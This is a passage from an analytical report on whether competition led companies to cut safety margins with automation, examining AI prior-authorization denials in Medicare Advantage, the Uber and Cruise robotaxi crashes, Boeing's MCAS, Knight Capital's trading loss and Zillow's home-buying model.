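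This counts against the simple claim that competition forces insurers to refuse care. The market has also become more concentrated, with the three largest insurers' share of members rising from 32% in 2008 to 58% in 2023. A large insurer can spread the cost of developing a model over more members, and hospitals may find it harder to refuse its patients. But national size is a poor measure of competition, because even the largest insurer may have strong rivals in many counties. A direct test would compare one insurer's denial rates in counties with more and fewer rivals. The inspector general has recommended that the government regularly collect data on individual requests, which would make such a study easier.

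The desire for profit may matter more than competition. For-profit plans denied 13% of requests for skilled nursing facilities and nonprofit plans denied 8%, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, an article by LeadingAge, an association of care providers. In 2022, CVS put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward", a calculation that a monopolist could also have made.

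Competition could also protect patients, because hospitals notice denials even if members don't. In a survey that the Senate subcommittee cites, 19% of health systems had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan in 2023. Losing hospitals makes a plan less attractive to members. Insurers have dropped some prior authorization requirements after complaints from providers and the public, but have kept those for care after a hospital stay.

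Switching insurers may not help a patient much if both insurers use the same contractor. naviHealth handles requests for several competing insurers, so it may also review the next request from a member who leaves UnitedHealthcare because of a denial.

Not every denial is harmful. Ross and Herman acknowledge that nursing homes used to increase their profits by keeping patients as long as possible. Some studies, mostly using data from 2018 or earlier, found that Medicare Advantage patients received less care after leaving the hospital than patients in traditional Medicare, but did as well or better. An insurer that refuses only unnecessary stays can offer lower premiums without harming patients. Denial rates don't distinguish this insurer from one that refuses necessary care.

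### Insurers and hospitals automate against each other

In 2024, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that 84% used AI for some purpose. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), a summary of their January article in *Health Affairs*, reports that 37% used it for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims.

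Mello and colleagues note that many insurers don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias. One large insurer has about 1,000 AI tools, too many to oversee properly. Firms may be skipping tests because they are hurrying to keep up with each other, or because testing costs money and nobody requires it. The survey figures don't show which explanation is right.

Hospitals have also adopted AI, using it to write authorization requests and to appeal denials. Mello and colleagues call the result an arms race. This contest could reduce human review even though hospitals and insurers don't compete for the same customers. A reviewer who works eight hours and handles 20 requests a day has 24 minutes for each. If hospitals' software doubles the number of requests and the insurer hires no more reviewers, that falls to 12 minutes.

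Easier appeals could also make insurers more careful. At the appeal and success rates that the inspector general found, 83% of denials for skilled nursing facilities stand. If software raised the share of denials that patients appeal from 18% to 60% and the success rate stayed the same, only 43% would stand, and a wrongful denial would be much less profitable. The success rate would probably fall, though, because patients would also appeal weaker cases.

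Insurers might try to predict which patients will appeal denials. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed. An internal email described the goal as making the correct decision early to avoid appeals. The Senate subcommittee suspected that the company cared mainly about these cases rather than wrongful denials in general. A model that learned to deny only patients who were unlikely to appeal would lower the appeal rate without making decisions fairer.

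Mello and colleagues also see clear benefits. Insurers approve more than 93% of prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage, so software that immediately approved the obvious ones would spare many patients a delay and leave reviewers more time for difficult cases. Insurers have not published the data needed to tell whether this is happening.

### Laws that require a human reviewer

Some states now require a person to make or review these decisions. Since July 2026, Arizona's House Bill 2175 has required a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. A rule like this reduces the competitive disadvantage of careful review, because rivals in the same state have to do it too.

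Having a person review coverage denials doesn't guarantee that the review is careful. A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its software let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second, according to Potter. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary that points towards denial may bias even a conscientious reviewer. They recommend that a medical professional assess complex requests without such a summary, even if this takes longer.

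State laws also do little to protect the patients for whom insurers use nH Predict. Federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans, as it did several of the claims against UnitedHealth, so these patients depend mainly on federal regulators to require a proper review.

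## Investigations of self-driving cars

Inquiries into two American crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2023, give an unusually detailed picture of what companies knew when they put self-driving cars on public roads. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can replay its sensor recordings, read the company's messages and question its staff, whereas outsiders rarely learn how an insurer decided to deny a particular claim.

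Much of the risk from self-driving cars is an externality, because it falls on pedestrians. Some managers also believed they were racing competitors to launch. In 2016, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told Business Insider that Uber would not survive if another company launched a much cheaper driverless service first.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

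The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it expected or did |
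|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
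| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path; began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently |

The software detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, since braking from 44 mph took about two seconds. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's lane. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

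Uber knew that people did this. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them, but did not design its software to account for them.

When Uber's software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

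The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. If the car had immediately braked at that rate, it would have hit her at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.2), or about 8 metres per second (18 mph), instead of 39 mph.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

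Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and set which system had priority. Both systems ran together when Uber resumed testing nine months later, so the conflict could be solved with some time and engineering work.

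Until autumn 2017, Uber put two operators in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who took notes on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars and that the tablet had made recording simple enough for one person.

The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. People are very poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, and this operator had already completed the route 73 times.

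Two of Uber's safety commitments were weak in practice, though their wording did not change. The company banned phones in its cars, but supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the in-car cameras that could have shown whether operators obeyed. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking the rule in the 11 months to February 2018, so it knew about the problem before the crash. It also promised drug tests before employment, at random and after accidents, but never tested the operator involved in the crash, even after Herzberg's death.

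Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

### Evidence of rivalry at Uber

The NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and lists Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It does not attribute any part of the crash to competition. The closest it comes is Uber's remark about running more test cars, but a company without competitors would also want more testing for the same wages.

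The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested another motive in a separate statement. He wrote that Uber dropped the second operator because the tests were going well and the recording had become easier, and he called this complacency. If he was right, overconfidence explains at least part of the decision. Fortune (2019) reported that some rivals, such as Cruise, used two operators.

The evidence of a race comes from news reports and a lawsuit. In 2017, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, sued Uber over stolen trade secrets. In a message revealed by the case, Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving work, told Kalanick that he saw it as a race they needed to win. After the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's staff were under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. According to the newspaper, Uber was struggling to reach 13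 miles between operator interventions in Arizona, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in California.

The Information later published an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, had sent to executives five days before Herzberg's death. Miller warned that the test cars were routinely having accidents and urged Uber to run far fewer of them.

This makes it likely that competitive pressure affected Uber's testing in general. The evidence that it led Uber to remove the second operator is weaker, because Uber had fired Levandowski in May 2017 and Kalanick had resigned as chief executive in June, months before the change. Their successors may have felt the same urgency, but the messages aren't evidence of that.

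Governments were competing too. California required a permit for testing, and Uber refused to get one when it put cars on San Francisco's streets in December 2016. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them. Arizona required no application or safety plan as long as a person sat in the car. The episode fits Askell and colleagues' concern that companies can escape strict rules by moving.

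Pennsylvania took a different approach after the crash by offering a voluntary permit, which required companies to show how they would train operators and keep them attentive. All six companies testing there applied, and state officials told the NTSB that the companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval. All six also used two operators per vehicle. Rival companies will evidently use a second operator when each expects to gain from showing that it is careful, although the Tempe crash may also have persuaded them.

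### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Five years later, Cruise was a leading operator of robotaxis (driverless taxis). General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of it. On October 2, 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the light and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

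Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing with California's utilities regulator.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive driver wouldn't have driven on afterwards. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made the software reject that spot as a place to stop. One camera showed the woman's legs beside the rear wheel, but the software didn't recognise them as part of a person.

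Regulators did not hear about the dragging when Cruise met them the next day, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then. A Cruise engineer had told colleagues at 3:45 that morning. Notes from an internal meeting before one of the briefings described the car's movement and the dragging as "the biggest issue".

Nobody from Cruise brought up the dragging. In meetings with the mayor's office, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video and waited for questions. Poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and they asked no questions. In an afternoon meeting with city agencies, the video played normally and officials asked about the dragging.

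Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day, but its first two written crash reports did not mention that the robotaxi had dragged the woman. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing those reports. Cruise showed journalists a shorter video that ended before the robotaxi hit her, and kept showing it after managers knew what happened next.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead them. Cruise paid for this investigation (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but didn't interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report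 to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

**Pressure to expand.** In Cruise's filing, expansion is mostly background. The company had charged for driverless rides since June 2022 and was pursuing services in Phoenix and Austin. Quinn Emanuel notes that Cruise was also trying to expand in San Francisco when early news reports wrongly blamed its car for the first collision. Executives felt "under siege" and concentrated on correcting those reports. The law firm didn't examine whether Cruise had expanded too quickly, because the safety of Cruise's cars was outside the investigation's scope.

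In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise insiders blamed a culture that put speed before safety, and that chief executive Kyle Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its smaller rival Lyft. This is the most direct evidence of rivalry at Cruise, but it comes from insiders speaking after a disaster, when many of them had reason to blame Vogt.

The inquiry shows that concern for reputation can work against safety. The threat of losing customers, which keeps companies honest in Klein and Leffler's model, also gives them a reason to hide failures. Cruise's executives cared so much about public opinion that it distracted them from telling regulators what had happened.

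### The price Cruise paid

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, 2023. The company then paused its driverless services everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior executives resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Cruise also cut 24% of its staff.

Fines were a small part of the cost. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. California's utilities regulator settled for $112,500, and NHTSA separately fined Cruise $1.5 million. With the criminal fine, the total was about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business.

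A company that expected only the fines would have had little financial reason to be careful. Losing a permit is a much stronger deterrent because it stops all revenue in the state while the company still has to pay its engineers. But the suspension can't explain the whole $10 billion loss, as the business was losing money before the crash. GM said it was leaving the robotaxi market because of the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

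### Tesla and Waymo in 2026

Tesla launched its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or brake pedal, in Austin on September 3, 2026. ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) reports that the next day NHTSA began to investigate whether the car met federal safety rules. Tesla had certified the car itself, as American law allows, and NHTSA said it would audit the data behind that certification.

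The Cybercab has no controls that would let a passenger take over in an emergency. Removing them removes a safeguard, unless the software no longer needs one or passengers would make matters worse. The audit concerns compliance with vehicle standards, so it may not show how well the software drives. NHTSA had three other investigations open into Tesla, covering crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility; cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road; and the late reporting of crashes.

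Tesla's share price rose on the day of the launch and fell by more than 5% in early trading after NHTSA announced its inquiry. Investors seem to have rewarded the launch and punished the inquiry. If they usually react this way, a company gains from moving quickly only as long as regulators don't object. But one company's share price over two days is very weak evidence of a general pattern.

Waymo has a stronger reputation for caution, but it is also under investigation. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of its cars after reports that they had passed school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Waymo said it had finished a software fix on November 17, 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

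In one of the incidents, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus in Austin and received help from a human operator in Michigan, but it still drove past while the stop arms were out.

Austin's school district counted 19 violations during the 2025 school year. It asked Waymo to stop driving while buses picked up and dropped off children until the problem was solved, and Waymo declined, according to press reports in late 2025. Waymo would have lost the rides at those hours if it had paused. The public record doesn't show whether it feared losing passengers to Tesla, which was operating in the same city, or simply believed that its fix would work.

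### Why crash rates are hard to compare

Crash rates would be a better way to judge whether companies have become careless. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. OPB reported nearly 400 crashes in 11 months. Tesla accounted for about 70% of them, but NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank companies. Tesla had far more cars with these systems on the road than most rivals. It also learns of crashes automatically from its cars, while other carmakers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains.

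The reports also don't include how many miles each company's cars drove. Even with that figure, comparing crash rates can be misleading if one company keeps an employee in the car, as Tesla did when it began its Austin robotaxi service in 2025. Suppose company A has 30 crashes in 10 million driverless miles, and company B has two crashes in a million miles with an employee on board. B has the lower rate, at two crashes per million miles compared with A's three, but if B's employees prevented three other crashes, its cars would have had five without them.

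Companies also drive in different conditions, and one that keeps to quiet suburbs in dry weather should have fewer crashes than one that serves a city centre at night. In 2025, Tesla had NHTSA withhold its descriptions of robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders couldn't check who had hit whom.

Waymo has published the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, in a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The researchers work for Waymo, but they used crash reports that the company has to file with NHTSA, so others can check much of the analysis.

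These differences are too large to be explained by minor flaws in the comparison. The comparison is less informative about deaths, because Americans suffer only about 1.3 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles, with a roughly even chance of none. The comparison also does not describe Waymo's conduct in every situation, since a car can illegally pass many school buses without hitting a child.

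Small fleets' records provide even less evidence of safety. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before its first pedestrian injury. A fleet that injured a pedestrian every 2.5 million miles on average would still have a 14% chance of driving five million miles without injuring one. A company with an unsafe car can therefore have a clean record by luck, and its managers may believe in good faith that the car is safe.

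The main limitation of these studies is that they compare a company's cars with human drivers, not with the same company's cars under less competition. Waymo's cars may be much safer than human drivers even if Waymo tests them less than it would without competition from Tesla.

### Did competition favour the careless or the careful?

On one reading of this history, rivalry led companies to reduce their safety margins. Uber was far behind Waymo, removed the second operator from each car so that it could run more cars, and tested with the factory-installed automatic emergency braking switched off. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams are most inclined to take risks. Cruise was also trying to catch up with Waymo, but its best-documented failure was not telling regulators the truth, and a monopolist might also have hidden an embarrassing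 accident.

On the other reading, the market and regulators removed the careless companies. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020, and GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business four years later. Waymo, which has the best-documented safety record, stayed in business and expanded. This fits the version of the race model in which a disaster ruins only the company responsible. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco after Cruise lost its permit, although Toyota had briefly paused its tests after the Tempe crash.

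The second reading explains the outcome better, but it overstates the market's role. California stopped Cruise by suspending its permit before passengers had much chance to react. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests only after Herzberg's death. Uber also sold its self-driving unit in a year when the pandemic had badly damaged its main business, so it might have sold the unit even without the crash. In each case, the correction came after someone had suffered harm that more careful testing should have prevented.

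Waymo's caution may also have little to do with competition. The company began as a Google project in 2009, years before Cruise or Uber's self-driving unit existed, and had a very rich owner. A company with a long lead and plenty of money can take precautions that companies trying to catch up think they can't. There are too few companies to separate the effects of money, experience and management from those of competitive pressure.

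The inquiries are consistent with both readings, since pressure from rivals may lead a company to take a risk and a regulator may later remove it from the market for doing so. How many people get hurt in between depends on how soon anyone outside the company can see the risk. Pennsylvania asked companies about their operators before testing began, whereas Arizona learned how Uber supervised its operators after a fatal crash.

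Waymo's response to the school bus inquiry could provide better evidence, because Waymo now competes with Tesla, a large company that promises cheap rides. If Waymo's records show that managers decided against keeping its cars away from school buses for fear of losing riders to Tesla, the records would link a safety decision to competition from a particular company. Neither the NTSB's report on Uber nor Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise contains such a finding.

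## Inquiries into Boeing, Knight Capital and Zillow

The US House of Representatives' inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX airliner comes closer than the self-driving inquiries to linking a safety decision to a particular rival. The 737 MAX is one of three well-documented cases in which a company trusted automation on weak grounds. Boeing's failure killed passengers and crew, while the stockbroker Knight Capital and the property website Zillow mostly lost their own money. Zillow's system was a learned model, but Boeing's and Knight's software followed hand-written rules, so those two cases are evidence about how companies decide to trust automation, not about how learned models fail.

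### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010, the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% greater fuel efficiency. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing would probably develop a new plane rather than put new engines on its competing 737.

Boeing dropped its plans for a new plane because of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade. In spring 2011, the airline's chief executive told Boeing that American was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus, according to a New York Times article cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing put larger engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3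 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

This is unusually good evidence that a rival changed a company's decision, because Boeing had stated its earlier plan only months before. But updating an old plane isn't necessarily dangerous. Whether competition contributed to the crashes depends on how Boeing dealt with the consequences of the new engines.

The engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, the plane can stall, meaning its wings no longer produce enough lift. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down.

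MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

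A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS activated more than 20 times. On March 10, 2019, another false reading activated it four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

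### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing relied on the pilots to correct any error by MCAS. In its safety assessment, it assumed that they would quickly notice an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, counter it without exceptional skill, and follow a memorized procedure to switch off the stabilizer's electric motor if the movement continued. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", a rating that did not require a second sensor.

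Boeing had pilots test the hazard in a simulator, but the tests moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake and triggered speed and altitude warnings. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on both accident flights, and on the Lion Air plane's previous flight, did not match Boeing's assumptions. The crew of that previous flight landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem. Switching off the motor could therefore work, but pilots dealing with several other warnings might not think of it in time.

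A simulator test in November 2012 had already given Boeing reason to doubt its assumptions. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance is based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and no rule required it to.

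In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Three months later, Boeing extended the system to lower speeds without repeating its analysis of what would happen if parts failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the committee's staff that he hadn't known MCAS used only one sensor.

### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

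Airlines save money if pilots can switch to a new plane without training in a simulator. In December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each 737 MAX if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options for another 191 planes, so the requirement could have cost Boeing up to about $391 million. Boeing's chief technical pilot also warned in 2015 that some other customers would have trouble finding enough simulators.

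In June 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. The House committee concedes that this was technically accurate. On March 30, 2016, hours after managers approved extending MCAS to lower speeds, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the extension, and the committee couldn't establish whether the chief technical pilot knew. That August, the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training that took about two hours.

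Boeing also rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed display that pilots could compare with the measured speed. Managers objected to its cost and feared it would require simulator training.

By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, about 49 times the largest possible discount to Southwest. Avoiding the training would have been a bad bet even for shareholders if it saved only that discount and raised the probability of such a loss by more than about 2 percentage points. The true saving was probably larger, since some airlines might otherwise have bought from Airbus.

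The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, concluded that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule at the expense of safety. The evidence is strong for simulator training, because Boeing put a price on it in a customer contract. It is weaker for the decision to rely on one sensor, because the report cites no document in which Boeing considered a second sensor and rejected it to keep up with Airbus.

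Weak regulation also contributed. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS, but no violation of its rules. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Boeing's priorities may have had little to do with competition from Airbus. Current and former employees told the committee that accountants had gradually displaced engineers after a merger in 1997. Between 2013 and 2019, Boeing spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks, so it could have afforded the Southwest discount many times over. Shareholders might have wanted the same payouts even if Boeing had been a monopoly.

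One of Boeing's broken safety commitments is hard to attribute to competition with Airbus. The manual that Boeing gave Lion Air in August 2018 described an alert that would appear if the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had known for a year that the alert didn't work on more than 80% of the planes, but had postponed the repair until 2020 so that it would coincide with the launch of a new model. It told neither the airlines nor the FAA. Postponing the repair would have been convenient for Boeing even without a competitor.

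### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight changed its software so its customers could take part. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what went wrong.

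The program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges ran on eight servers and still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked.

Knight intended to delete the old function and reused its switch to turn on the new programme. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

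When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. The server sent the exchanges millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders, and traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those run the old function too. The company lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it. The SEC also fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

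Knight could have prevented the loss or stopped it early. From 8:01 that morning, its system sent staff 97 emails about an error involving the old function, but nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to any control that would stop trading.

The SEC approved the exchange's programme on July 3, less than a month before it started, and Knight began installing the new code on July 27. Knight might have lost customers to another broker if it had missed the first day. However, the SEC made no finding that Knight hurried or feared its rivals. It was investigating whether Knight had adequate controls, so it had little reason to ask about motives. A deadline in 2012 also can't explain why the unused function had been on Knight's servers for nine years.

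### Zillow's offers for homes

Zillow bought and resold homes through a service called Zillow Offers, which competed with Opendoor and others. An algorithm and specialist pricing analysts originally set the offers, according to the investors' complaint summarized in *Jaeger v. Zillow* (U.S. District Court, 2024). In February 2021, Zillow announced that its algorithms would generate initial offers to homeowners.

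A company that buys homes using a model of this kind can lose money even if the model's estimates are right on average. Suppose the model values two homes at $400,000 each, but one is worth $380,000 and the other $420,000. If Zillow offers $400,000 for both, and the owners know what their homes are worth, only the owner of the $380,000 home will sell, and Zillow will lose $20,000.

The investors allege that Zillow's managers made the problem worse. Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month but was falling behind its competitors by early 2021. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the investors say Zillow missed its buying targets in June because its algorithms underestimated how fast prices were rising. Under a plan called Project Ketchup, managers then added "overlays" that raised offers above the algorithms' figures. In the complaint,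 published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), the investors allege that Zillow meanwhile told the market it had improved the model.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Zillow closed its home-buying service and cut a quarter of its workforce.

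Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the difficulty of predicting house prices. Zillow also said that the business would need too much capital and make its earnings too volatile, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. If the investors are right, though, much of the loss came from managers who overrode the model. Suppose the model values a home at $400,000, managers add $20,000 to the offer, and the home later sells for $390,000. The model's error accounts for $10,000 of the $30,000 loss, and the managers' decision accounts for the other $20,000. Zillow's announcement doesn't divide the write-down this way.

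No court has tested the allegations yet. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027. Zillow doesn't seem to dispute that it used overlays. An appeals ruling that Zillow (2026) submitted to the Supreme Court records the company's argument that it first disclosed them in November 2021. Why managers added the overlays, and how much the overlays cost, remains uncertain. Managers may have wanted to catch up with competitors, or they may have believed the model was wrong, as it apparently had been that spring.

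In either case, human intervention did not make the automated system safer. The model's lower offers had limited how many homes Zillow bought, and the managers removed that limit.

### Losing one's own money

| | Boeing | Knight Capital | Zillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Rules written by hand | Rules written by hand | Learned model with managers' adjustments |
| Weak point | Tests left out the false sensor reading | Nobody checked the eighth server | Offers relied on uncertain price forecasts |
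| Who suffered most | Passengers and crew | The company and its shareholders | The company, its shareholders and staff |
| Evidence of pressure from rivals | Strong for the decision to update the 737 and avoid simulator training | Only a short timetable | Allegations in a lawsuit |

Knight and Zillow took risks with automation even though they stood to bear much of the harm themselves, so companies don't take such risks only when the harm falls on others. Knight's trades moved share prices, which cost some other traders money and benefited others, but Knight bore most of the loss. If a second technician's check had cost $1,000, it would have paid for itself by preventing one such loss in 460,000 installations. Knight almost certainly either never considered the danger or badly underestimated it, rather than weighing these figures and deciding against the check.

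Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the real market. It fixed that problem but did not review its controls more broadly.

The externality argument could still apply within a company, because shareholders bear the losses from managers' decisions. A manager who meets a target may get a bonus, and may have left by the time the losses appear. Boeing gave the 737 MAX's chief project engineer restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. There is no comparable evidence that anyone at Knight benefited from skipping the check.

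How soon a company stops may depend more on who bears the loss. Zillow announced that it was closing its home-buying service when it disclosed the write-down. Boeing kept delivering planes after the first crash, and the FAA grounded them only after the second. Boeing's shares rose from $383 shortly before the first crash to $440 shortly before the second, so investors apparently didn't expect the deaths of 189 people to cost the company much. Other news also affects share prices, but Boeing was under less financial pressure to stop than Zillow.

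### Hindsight and selection

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was, once one knows that it happened. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records, then called the engineer's question about a single sensor "remarkably prophetic". Boeing had listed 201 significant differences between the 737 MAX and an earlier model. Its engineers probably asked worried questions about many of them, but people tend not to remember the ones that had satisfactory answers. The committee also mentions a countdown clock in the programme's conference room, although successful projects too have deadlines and clocks.

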